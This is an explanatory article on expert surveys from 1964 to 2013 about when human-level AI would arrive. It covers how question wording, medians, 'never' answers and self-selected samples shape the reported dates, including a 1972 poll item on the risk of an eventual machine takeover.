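# Expert surveys on human-level AI conducted before 2016

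## What did these surveys ask, and how should their dates be read?

In expert surveys on human-level AI, researchers, conference attendees or other informed people estimate when it will arrive. The term roughly means a machine that matches people across a broad range of mental work, though every organiser defined it differently. About a dozen such surveys took place between the 1960s and 2013, most with a few dozen answers or fewer. Some of the earliest were Delphi studies, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers from each round. Most of the later ones were short questionnaires handed out at a conference or sent round afterwards.

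The surveys collected opinions, and some organisers said they could offer nothing firmer. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of computer scientists. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), he wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and could only record samples of subjective opinion. Forty years later, two Oxford philosophers polled four groups of experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the field and told readers not to expect well-founded predictions.

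People still cite these polls because they show what informed people expected before surveys of several hundred researchers began in 2016, and well before the AI systems of the 2020s gave anyone reason to revise those expectations. Bostrom also used the 2012–2013 results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them far more readers than a questionnaire with 170 responses would normally get. They have stayed in circulation, and Müller and Bostrom (2025) posted *Future progress in artificial intelligence* to a public preprint server nearly thirteen years after sending the first invitations.

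### What counts as human-level AI

Michie's respondents estimated how many years away a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. In 2006 the audience at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field, chose when machines could first "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked about several milestones, including the Turing test, which a machine passes by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person.

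These wordings describe different machines. A system that keeps accounts, drafts contracts and writes software as well as the average employee could be close to HLMI while falling far short of "every other aspect of human intelligence". The Turing test is harder to compare with the others because its difficulty depends on how it is run. A few minutes of small talk demand much less than a long interrogation by an expert, and one of Goertzel's respondents pointed out that a very capable machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass. Michie attached no test to "adult human level".

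The same respondents can give very different dates for different milestones. Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people, and according to Müller and Bostrom, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. This fifteen-year spread is about as large as the differences between polls that people sometimes try to explain by who was surveyed.

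Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI able to handle any kind of intellectual task, because it is also the name of the research community that set out to build such a system, and they did not want to tie the questionnaire to one camp. They later conceded that their own definition should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A 2011 poll at an AGI conference left the definition to each respondent, asking when they expected "AGI (however I define it)". The abbreviation HLMI needs particular care because surveys from 2016 on apply it to a stricter standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

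Some questions were also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked for dates assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress. The answers are slightly too early if read as unconditional forecasts. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption, but also sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe stops progress first, puts the overall chance at about 45%.

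### One date or three

The simplest question asks for a single date when human-level AI will arrive. Respondents can mean different things by their answers. For example, they might mean the most likely year, or the year by which they think it is more likely than not to have arrived.

A respondent might see a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2040, a 30% chance that it arrives in the 2040s, a 20% chance spread evenly over the second half of the century, and a 40% chance that it comes after 2100 or never. This person might well answer "2045", because the 2040s are by far the most likely decade. But the chances add up to only 40% by 2050 and reach 50% around 2075, so the same person could also honestly answer "2075", which is thirty years later.

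To remove this ambiguity, several later polls asked for the years by which the respondent thinks the chance that human-level AI exists will have reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The same respondent would then write 2040, 2075 and, depending on how the last 40% divides, either some year far beyond 2100 or "never". The three answers show how unsure the person is, which a single answer of "2045" does not.

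AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of these polls by a research project on the future of AI, treats single dates as possibly equivalent to 50% dates, but notes that nobody knows how respondents interpreted the question. There is slight evidence that some respondents mean something else. Goertzel's team asked 21 participants for a "best estimate" alongside dates at several levels of confidence, and according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, one participant's best estimate does not seem to have been a 50% date. The AI@50 answers are even harder to read as 50% dates, because that survey asked for the *earliest* time, and a careful respondent could have given something nearer a 10% date.

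### Reading a median

Organisers usually summarise the answers by their median, the middle answer when the dates are put in order, with "never" counted as the latest. If five people give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and never, the median is 2040. These answers have no mean, because "never" can't be added to a year. Leaving out the person who answered "never" gives a mean of about 2051, but this excludes the most sceptical person in the group and also moves the median to halfway between 2035 and 2040.

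Very late dates distort a mean even when nobody answers "never". Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. If one person in a group of 29 changes an answer from 2100 to 5000, the mean rises by 100 years, while a median of 2050 stays the same. Across their whole sample, the 50% date had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. The median is the better summary because a few very late answers barely move it, but for the same reason it doesn't show how late those answers are.

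If the answers "2100" and "never" in the example of five were 2041 and 2042 instead, the median would still be 2040, even though the group would nearly agree instead of disagreeing deeply. A median date therefore doesn't show how much the respondents agree. The three medians together also need not match any one person's view, because each comes from a separate ranking. The person in the middle for the 10% date may be near the end for the 90% date.

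Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians instead of counting them as the latest dates. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only 7 of 170 respondents answered "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. Counting those 28 as the latest answers would move the median to about 60% of the way through the list of actual dates, ordered from earliest to latest, so the published 90% median of 2075 is probably somewhat early.

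Sandberg and Bostrom noted that people typically answered in whole decades, so a gap between medians of 2040 and 2050 may be only one step on the scale respondents used.

### Who answered

The response rate is the share of the people invited who answered. Suppose an organiser writes to 100 researchers, 29 reply, and 15 of those 29 expect human-level AI by 2050. That is a slim majority of the replies, but the number who hold that view among all 100 could be anything from 15 to 86, depending on what the 71 who did not reply think. Self-selection is a separate problem. Members of a self-selected sample chose to take part, or the organiser reached them because they already cared about the subject, so they may not represent the field even if nearly all of them answer. The highest response rate in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65%, came from people at AGI conferences, whom the two describe as committed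 to the view that research should return to general intelligence. Small samples make both problems worse, since with 21 answers the median is one person's answer, the eleventh in date order.

### The surveys from 1972 to 2013

Where a poll asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates, the last column gives the three medians in that order.

| Year | Group | Answers | Type of question | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
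| 1972 | Michie: British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Number of years, in fixed steps | 50 years (2022) |
| 2005 | Bainbridge: contributors to reports on converging technologies, few of them in AI | 26 | One date | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50: conference audience | 123 | Earliest date, in ranges | More than 50 years (after 2056) |
| 2007 | Klein: people who answered a futurist's online poll | 888 | One date | Between 2030 and 2050 |
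| 2009 | AGI-09: attendees of an AGI conference | 21 | Best estimate and confidence levels, for the Turing test | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence: attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| 2011 | AGI-11: attendees of an AGI conference | 60 | One date, in ranges | 2030 or later (nearly half chose "before 2030") |
| 2011–2012 | Kruel: interviewees, about half of them working on AGI | 37 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
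| 2012 on | Hanson: AI researchers, asked informally | About 10 | Share of the way to human level covered in 20 years | No date asked |
| 2012 | PT-AI: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 |
| 2012 | AGI: attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 |
| 2013 | EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 |
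| 2013 | TOP100: the most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 |
| 2012–2013 | The PT-AI, AGI, EETN and TOP100 groups pooled | 170 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

Michie, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Müller and Bostrom published their own results. Müller and Bostrom also printed the AI@50 counts, which they had obtained from the conference organisers. Several other rows rely on later summaries: AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* for 2005; Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, for the second poll of 2011; AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) for Hanson's conversations; and the AI Impacts catalogue for Klein and Kruel. Such summaries can contain errors. For example, the catalogue lists medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but these are the medians of all four groups pooled. Müller and Bostrom's own 50% date for the most-cited authors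 is 2050, not 2040.

A predicted date also means little without the year of the survey. The median is often more useful when expressed as the number of years after the survey. For example, a median of 2040 was 31 years ahead in 2009 and 28 years ahead in 2012.

In the polls that asked for three dates, the median dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI all fall between 2020 and 2028, those for a 50% chance between 2035 and 2050, and those for a 90% chance between 2065 and 2150. The groups therefore agreed fairly well on the 10% and 50% dates, but much less on the 90% dates. Some of the agreement may come from asking the same people twice, since Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the people polled in 2009 and those who answered Sandberg and Bostrom's poll in 2011.

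## What did experts expect in the 1960s and 1970s?

Polls about intelligent machines go back at least to 1963, when the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US military, began a study of the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, which RAND staff had developed, to survey six panels of experts. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire.

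Probably few of the 82 respondents had first-hand knowledge of AI. The breakdown by profession includes 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 5 writers, but has no category for computer scientists, and the term "AI" was less than a decade old. Just over half of the respondents were RAND employees or consultants, and the others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

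The automation panel was small and its membership kept changing. It returned 10 questionnaires in the first round, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation rates that Gordon and Helmer printed imply that 26 people took part in at least one round. Four answered all four rounds, and eleven answered only one.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

The rounds were about two months apart. In the first, panel members named developments they thought possible. In the second, each member divided 100 percentage points among a series of time intervals for every development on the pooled list. Gordon and Helmer used these numbers to estimate the date by which that member gave the development a 50% chance of happening. In the last two rounds, members saw the majority's view and, on some disputed items, the minority's reasons for disagreeing.

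The report shows most of the automation results only as bars on a graph, but gives exact dates for a few. The last column below shows the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.

| Development | Median 50% date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
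| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Direct electrical connection between a brain and a computer, to extend a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum income | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

The graph lists 25 developments in order of median date, which gives rough dates for the items between these rows. The panel expected grammatically correct automatic translation between 1974 and 1979, and expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in the same period. It expected robots for household work and refuse collection between 1979 and 1990, and automated highways with self-steering cars after the IQ machine, between 1990 and 2010.

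The IQ machine is the closest of these to human-level AI, but it is much narrower. Fewer than one person in a thousand scores above 150, yet a machine could do so and be unable to run an office or look after a child. The panel had at first considered a far more ambitious item, computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the test score to remove ambiguity. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Citing the study as a forecast of human-level AI by 1990 therefore mistakes the panel's answers about the test score for answers about the original item.

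With the new wording, the median was 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the fourth, while the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Between the two rounds, the panel had seen a minority opinion that such a machine would come within 20 years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. That argument may have persuaded some members, but the clarification of "comprehends" also made the task easier, and at least four of the nineteen people who answered the fourth round had not answered the third. It is impossible to tell how much of the five-year shift came from people changing their minds.

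Gordon and Helmer saw the same problem in the study as a whole. Across the items they asked about more than once, the typical spread of answers fell to about five-eighths of its original size. On the automation panel it fell only to 73%, the weakest convergence of the four panels they compared. They thought clearer wording had probably helped narrow the answers, and they listed turnover among panel members as one of the study's faults.

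They noticed two patterns that help in reading later surveys. The middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as remained until the event, so an event 26 years away would have a spread of about 26 years. The IQ machine's spread of 16 years was therefore unusually narrow. Three of the panels also gave dates by which they were 90% sure the event would happen, and the wait until the 90% date was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% date. By that rule, a 50% date of 1990 corresponds to a 90% date of about 2011. In the 2012–2013 survey, the pooled 90% date was more than twice as far away as the 50% date, which suggests that its respondents had more doubt about the later years than the RAND panels did.

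### Adult human level

Michie asked directly about human-level AI in 1972, first at a small private meeting. From 11 to 15 June, he and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting. Nine of the ten came from AI research or related industries, including John McCarthy, who had named the field. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a lay assessor.

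*The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in London and New York. Powell found that Michie gave participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind. He asked them how many years away machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" were, on a scale from five to fifty, and asked the same about "significant industrial spin-off". He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay as it was, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines.

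Later in 1972 Michie put the same questions to his 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. He published the results in *Nature* the following February but did not mention there that the Serbelloni group had filled in the questionnaire first. He also did not explain how he chose the 67 or how many people he asked, so the response rate is unknown. The wording in the article is slightly stricter than the wording Powell found in the archive, because it refers to intelligence "at" adult human level rather than "approximating" it.

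Michie drew the answers as a curve and gave no percentages in the text. About 27% of the answers were for 20 years or less, 32% were for 50 years, and 42% were for more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The published results don't separate people in the last group who expected human-level AI in, say, 2030 from any who thought it would never come.

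The same graph has a curve for significant industrial spin-off, and two more for what AI would contribute to the study of the brain and what brain research would contribute to AI. Michie did not put numbers on these curves or comment on them, but he reported that most respondents thought achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Of those who answered the question about a takeover of human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

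These answers can be reconciled with the late dates because Michie asked about an *ultimate* takeover and set no time limit. A respondent could expect human-level machines in the 2040s and still call the risk substantial. The people at Villa Serbelloni had also talked about loss of control in a more ordinary sense. According to Powell, the outline that one of them wrote up includes "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and computers as aids for "political megalomaniacs". Michie repeated the first worry in *Nature*, where he imagined city dwellers depending on networks that nobody fully understood for traffic, banking and policing. Such networks could be dangerous without having adult human intelligence.

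Respondents in 1972 had mixed evidence from the machines of the time. Michie describes a checkers program that played at the level of a good county player, and a chemistry program, DENDRAL, that identified certain classes of organic compounds better than post-doctoral chemists did. A Stanford robot could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws by touch alone. But Michie thought that a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a machine than flying to the Moon and back. The Apollo computer had a ready-made routine for every probable situation, whereas a machine on its way to the shop might meet a blocked staircase or a locked door.

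Michie listed seven capabilities that a primitive but complete thinking system would need, including making plans, recovering from failed ones and learning general lessons from experience. Each of the seven already existed in some experimental program, he wrote, and complete working models seemed "not very far off". He thought general learning from examples was the least understood of the seven and the most central to intelligence. He treated the time needed to get from a working model to near-human performance as a separate question, and the poll is the only answer to it in his article.

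### What does "50 years" mean?

In Michie's survey, 27% of respondents chose 20 years or less and another 32% chose 50 years, so the median falls in the 50-year group. If everyone in that group meant exactly 50 years, the median date is 2022.

Michie offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to pick one or the other, and might well have read "50" as "within 50". On that reading, the group that chose 50 covers everything from 20 to 50 years. The median of the whole sample falls 23 points into this group of 32, or 72% of the way through it. If the group's expectations were spread evenly, the median is 20 + 0.72 × 30, or about 42 years, which gives a date of 2014.

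An intermediate reading is that people chose the nearest mark. The 50-year group then begins at 35 years, and the same calculation gives about 46 years, or 2018. The archival description doesn't settle which reading is right, because one can "place" a machine on a scale in any of these ways. A single figure such as "2022" is fine for a table, as long as no argument depends on the difference between 2014 and 2022.

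A more serious weakness is that the median could easily have been "more than 50 years", which could mean 2025 or 2200. If all 67 people answered the question, only six of them would have had to change their answer from 50 years to more than 50. Even if the 67 had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error on the 42% would have been about 12 points either way, so it is quite possible that most of the field expected to wait more than 50 years.

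Human-level AI is hard to date partly because it doesn't arrive on a particular day. Gordon and Helmer had already criticised themselves for asking for a specific date when the development was gradual. A third group, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), partly avoided this problem by asking about products in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They divided AI into areas and thought up hypothetical products that progress in each area might lead to. They then ran a Delphi study in which AI experts gave two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. The experts also judged whether the possible applications and their effects on society were likely and desirable. The four researchers worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, and their article in the July 1974 issue of *IEEE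 Spectrum* covers the same work.

Asking for two dates is useful because experts who agree about the technology may still disagree about the market. One person may give 1980 for a machine because a laboratory will have a working example by then, while another gives 1990 because people will be able to buy one. With a single question, these answers look like a ten-year disagreement about AI. Michie's respondents had no way to make this distinction. However, dates for a list of products do not give a date for human-level AI, since a machine could match people at every item on the list and fail at something nobody had thought to include. Firschein and colleagues themselves thought machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

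### Were early AI experts wildly optimistic?

People often say that the first generation of AI researchers expected human-level machines within a decade or two, usually citing a handful of quotations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

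Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed such predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that AI hype does seem to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions contain. Some predictions were also about narrower abilities than doing any work a man can do. In the late 1950s, for example, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which proved far too early.

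Michie's poll gives an indication of how many people shared the bolder views. Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985, 13 years after the poll. At most 27% of the answers are compatible with that date, and the true share is probably lower because the 27% includes everyone who said 20 years. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's 1967 forecast points to between 1992 and 1997. That is still earlier than about three-quarters of the answers suggest, unless many people who chose 50 years really meant 25. The *Life* quotation put human-level AI no later than 1978, within six years of the poll.

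The field as a whole was not wildly optimistic in 1972. More than a quarter of the respondents were very optimistic, but a larger group expected to wait more than half a century. The respondents' median estimate was 42 to 50 years ahead, which was more cautious than the pooled median of about 28 years in the 2012–2013 survey. Quotations give a different impression because people remember and repeat the striking ones.

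The field's views ten years earlier are harder to determine. By 1972 researchers had had some sharp disappointments, and Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" in machine translation. Some of the 67 respondents might have given much earlier dates if asked in 1962. The RAND panel answered at about the right time, but it was not a panel of AI researchers. Neither poll rules out that most of the small group working on AI in the early 1960s agreed with Simon.

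The RAND study suggests that optimism about technology was not peculiar to AI. Its summary for 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon as well as automatic translating machines. The science panel's median for controlled fusion power was 1986, and its median for breeding intelligent apes or other animals to do low-grade labour was 2020. One respondent wrote that there seemed to be "a feeling that hardly anything is beyond us". The automation panel, which expected high-IQ machines by 1990, was therefore similar to the other panels in its optimism, and its dates may reflect how people in 1964 thought about the future more than what they knew about computers.

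Powell describes Michie's forecasting as typical of an AI establishment whose overoptimistic projections others have blamed for the collapses in funding known as "AI winters". This criticism fits some of the people at Villa Serbelloni better than it fits the poll. McCarthy, for example, planned to tell the meeting that AI would allow people to understand the consequences of different policies much better. In the poll, however, 42% of the answers were for more than 50 years.

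Powell's evidence about funding raises a different doubt, which is that the experts who gave late dates may not have been entirely candid. While Michie was preparing the Serbelloni meeting, the mathematician James Lighthill was finishing a review of AI for the British government. Lighthill wanted to move funding away from building robots and was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie had originally planned to discuss only the threats from machine intelligence, such as unemployment and military dangers, but by the time of the meeting the agenda also covered benefits. The participants signed a conclusion that more time was needed before machine intelligence was "developed to any significant degree". Powell argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate, and that they were partly motivated by threats to their funding.

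Researchers in that position would have had good reason to promise useful products soon and put the alarming machines far in the future, but this can't explain much of the poll unless the 67 felt the same pressure. The Lighthill review concerned British AI, while some of the 67 were American and some were not AI researchers. A distant date also might not have helped anyone's funding, since a government that doubted the value of AI could just as well have taken it as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that many of the 67 thought the problem was very hard.

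Individual researchers kept making bold predictions after the funding cuts. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec outlined a system that he thought could provide a way to achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". That date would have put him among the most optimistic of Michie's respondents six years earlier.

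## What did the polls of 2005 to 2007 find after a gap of thirty years?

No poll from those years shows how many of Moravec's colleagues shared the view he gave in 1978. In 2016, Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on human-level AI conducted between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005.

The turn to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to one narrow task, probably explains more of the gap in surveys than the loss of funding does, because few people building narrow products had a reason to ask about human-level AI. Around 1973 DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI, and the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and the boom was largely in expert systems. One such program, which configured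 computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser adds another reason for the gap, which is that AI researchers remembered how badly the field's early forecasts had failed.

### Bainbridge's 26 contributors

William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation ran the 2005 poll, and AI was only a small part of it. He was interested in "converging technologies", the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging. From three reports on the subject he collected 76 possible outcomes of the merger, ranging from smart clothing to mining on the Moon. He asked 26 contributors to the reports when each would be achieved and how beneficial it would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The results are in an appendix to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge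 and Roco, 2005).

The item closest to human-level AI was having the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Its median date was 2085, 80 years ahead and the latest of all 76 items. The next latest was 2070, for being able to describe people's beliefs, desires and intentions as well-defined computational processes. The contributors expected a complete map of the connections in the human brain by 2050, so they apparently thought that decades of work would remain after that. They were also lukewarm about brain-equivalent machines, which scored 5.6 for benefit. Only six items scored lower, four of them military.

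The wording could make the date too early or too late as a forecast of human-level AI. Bainbridge asked when people would have the means to build such a machine, and they might not build it until later. But a machine could do most human jobs without working anything like a brain, so human-level AI might come well before 2085.

Bainbridge published only the medians, which he preferred because a few contributors had answered "never" to some items. The appendix doesn't show whether the 26 answers clustered around the median of 2085 or ranged from 2030 to "never". If all 26 people answered this item, the median is halfway between the thirteenth and fourteenth dates. People tend to give round years, so 2085 may be a date nobody chose, such as the midpoint between 2070 and 2100. If those were the two middle dates, one person moving from the earlier half to the later half would have pushed the median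 to 2100 or later.

The contributors were well informed about technology in general, but AI Impacts found that few worked in AI. They came mostly from government, national laboratories, universities and companies. Bainbridge described the poll as a convenient way to record their professional judgment of how much progress was still needed, and did not expect their predictions to be accurate.

### The vote at Dartmouth

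The AI@50 conference took place at Dartmouth College from 13 to 15 July 2006. The audience had wireless voting devices, and according to Müller and Bostrom, the organisers asked them 39 multiple-choice questions over the three days. Müller was a participant. The organisers did not publish the results, but he and Bostrom printed the answers to three questions from the first day.

One of the three was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording closely follows the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Dartmouth College (2006) printed the conjecture at the front of the conference programme. The audience was therefore voting on whether and when the field's founding idea would come true.

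Another question, with the same answer options, was about the earliest time that "we" would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought.

| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
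| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total | 123 | 110 |

Of the voters, 19% thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, while 46% thought people would understand the brain's architecture well enough by then. On the simulation question, 41% answered "never", compared with 14% on the brain question. If everyone who voted on the brain question also voted on the simulation question, at least 22 people answered "never" about simulation but gave a date for understanding the brain.

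Some of those 22 may have thought that people would know how to build the simulation but never build it. A likelier explanation is that the phrase "every other aspect" led them to answer "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that voters may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. Someone who thought machines would one day do all human work but never feel anything could reasonably have answered "never".

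The third published question was when people would understand the basic operations, or mental steps, of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who voted, 44 chose 50 years or less, including five who thought people already understood enough. Another 26 chose 100 years or more, and 19 chose "never".

### Who was in the audience?

Goertzel and colleagues described the AI@50 voters as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. That description fits the speakers better than the whole audience. The programme lists 32 main speakers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and five participants in the 1956 workshop. Even if all 32 voted, they cast only about a quarter of the 123 votes. DARPA also paid for 25 postdoctoral researchers to attend, and Muehlhauser thought many of the voters were probably college students. The votes were not broken down by group, so the senior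 researchers' views may have differed considerably from the totals.

The participants from 1956 disagreed. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would still fall short by then, and Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. The philosopher James Moor, who organised the conference, said in The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006) that AI had done some of the hard things early, while some of the easy things were almost impossible. His example was a machine that can be told something is a stairway but doesn't think of going up or down it.

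The day after the vote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in a talk that machines would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. The audience had voted on a broader question, but only nine of the 123 voters chose 25 years or less.

### How "never" moves the median

When the 123 votes are ordered from earliest to latest, the median is the 62nd. The first 23 votes came from people who expected success within 50 years, and the next 50 were for "more than 50 years", so the 62nd vote is in the second group. That answer has no upper limit, so the median is an unknown date after 2056.

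The median falls in the "more than 50 years" group even if the "never" votes are left out and only the other 73 are counted. But the "never" votes push the median later within that group. If the 50 people in the group had given dates spread evenly from 2056 to 2156, the median would be about 2083 without the "never" votes and about 2133 with them. If twelve people had switched from a date to "never", the median would have been "never".

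On the question about the brain's architecture, the share who answered "never" was much smaller, but still large enough to change the median. Among the 95 people who gave some kind of date, the median was between 26 and 50 years, which is before 2056. Including the 15 who answered "never" moves it to "more than 50 years".

### Klein's 888 answers

In August 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked one question in an informal online poll, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" At the time he worked with Novamente, a company trying to build AGI, and with the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with smarter-than-human AI. He received 888 answers, more than seven times as many as the AI@50 question received.

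*Klein AGI Survey*, from AI Impacts, reports that roughly half of the answers were before 2050, while AI Impacts' catalogue of surveys gives a median between 2030 and 2050. If both are right, the median is near 2050, about 43 years after 2007. Goertzel and colleagues reported that most respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years. These summaries don't show how many people gave very early dates or thought human-level AI would never happen.

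Klein's poll of 888 people is weaker evidence than a random sample of that size, which would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points. The respondents were "friends" of an unspecified kind, and nobody knows how many people saw the question and ignored it. People who knew an AGI enthusiast and answered a poll about superhuman AI were probably more inclined than most to expect it, and a larger sample from the same circle would have had the same problem.

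### Why do the dates differ by decades?

Klein's median was about 43 years ahead, Bainbridge's was 80, and AI@50's was more than 50, possibly much more. Some of the difference surely comes from the wording. A machine that lacks a single ability cannot simulate "every other aspect" of human intelligence, but it could still surpass people overall. The question matters even when the audience is the same. At AI@50, the share choosing 50 years or less rose from 19% to 46% when the subject changed from machines to the brain.

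Wording is a less convincing explanation for the early date in Klein's poll. Klein's question was about surpassing human intelligence, which sounds harder than matching it, so it should have produced later dates than Bainbridge's. AI@50 asked for the *earliest* time, which should have produced earlier dates than Klein's question did. The audiences probably account for much of the remaining difference, since Klein reached people interested in AGI while the other two polls mostly did not. But no two of these polls asked different groups the same question, so the results can't show how many years of the difference are due to wording and how many to audience.

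*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Bostrom's book, guesses that all three polls included especially many people who were not AI experts. That is a good reason not to treat any of them as the view of AI researchers in the mid-2000s. AI@50 comes closest, but its question was unusually demanding, and the known researchers may have been a minority of its audience.

Goertzel and colleagues saw broad agreement between AI@50, Klein's poll and their own 2009 survey. They wrote that all three suggested significant numbers of informed people thought human-level AI was likely by around the middle of the century. This fairly describes Klein's respondents, but it applies to at most 23 of the 123 people at AI@50. The other 100 thought human-level AI would take more than 50 years or would never happen.

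### A share of voters is not a probability

Respondents to all three polls gave a single date or range of dates, so the results show how many people favoured each answer but not how likely they thought it was. The 19% at AI@50 who chose 50 years or less therefore do not amount to a 19% chance of success by 2056. If all 123 voters had put the chance of success by 2056 at 45% and expected machines to succeed eventually, they could all have chosen "more than 50 years", and the share choosing 50 years or less would have been 0%.

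The answer "never" is just as ambiguous. Someone who saw a 45% chance that machines would ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and a 10% chance that they would by 2030, could honestly have chosen it. The 41% who answered "never" may include people who were sure this was impossible and people who thought it only somewhat unlikely.

Bainbridge's 2085 has the same limitation, because a contributor who gave that date might have thought there was a real chance of brain-equivalent machines by 2030, or almost none before 2070.

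## What did the people trying to build general AI expect in 2009?

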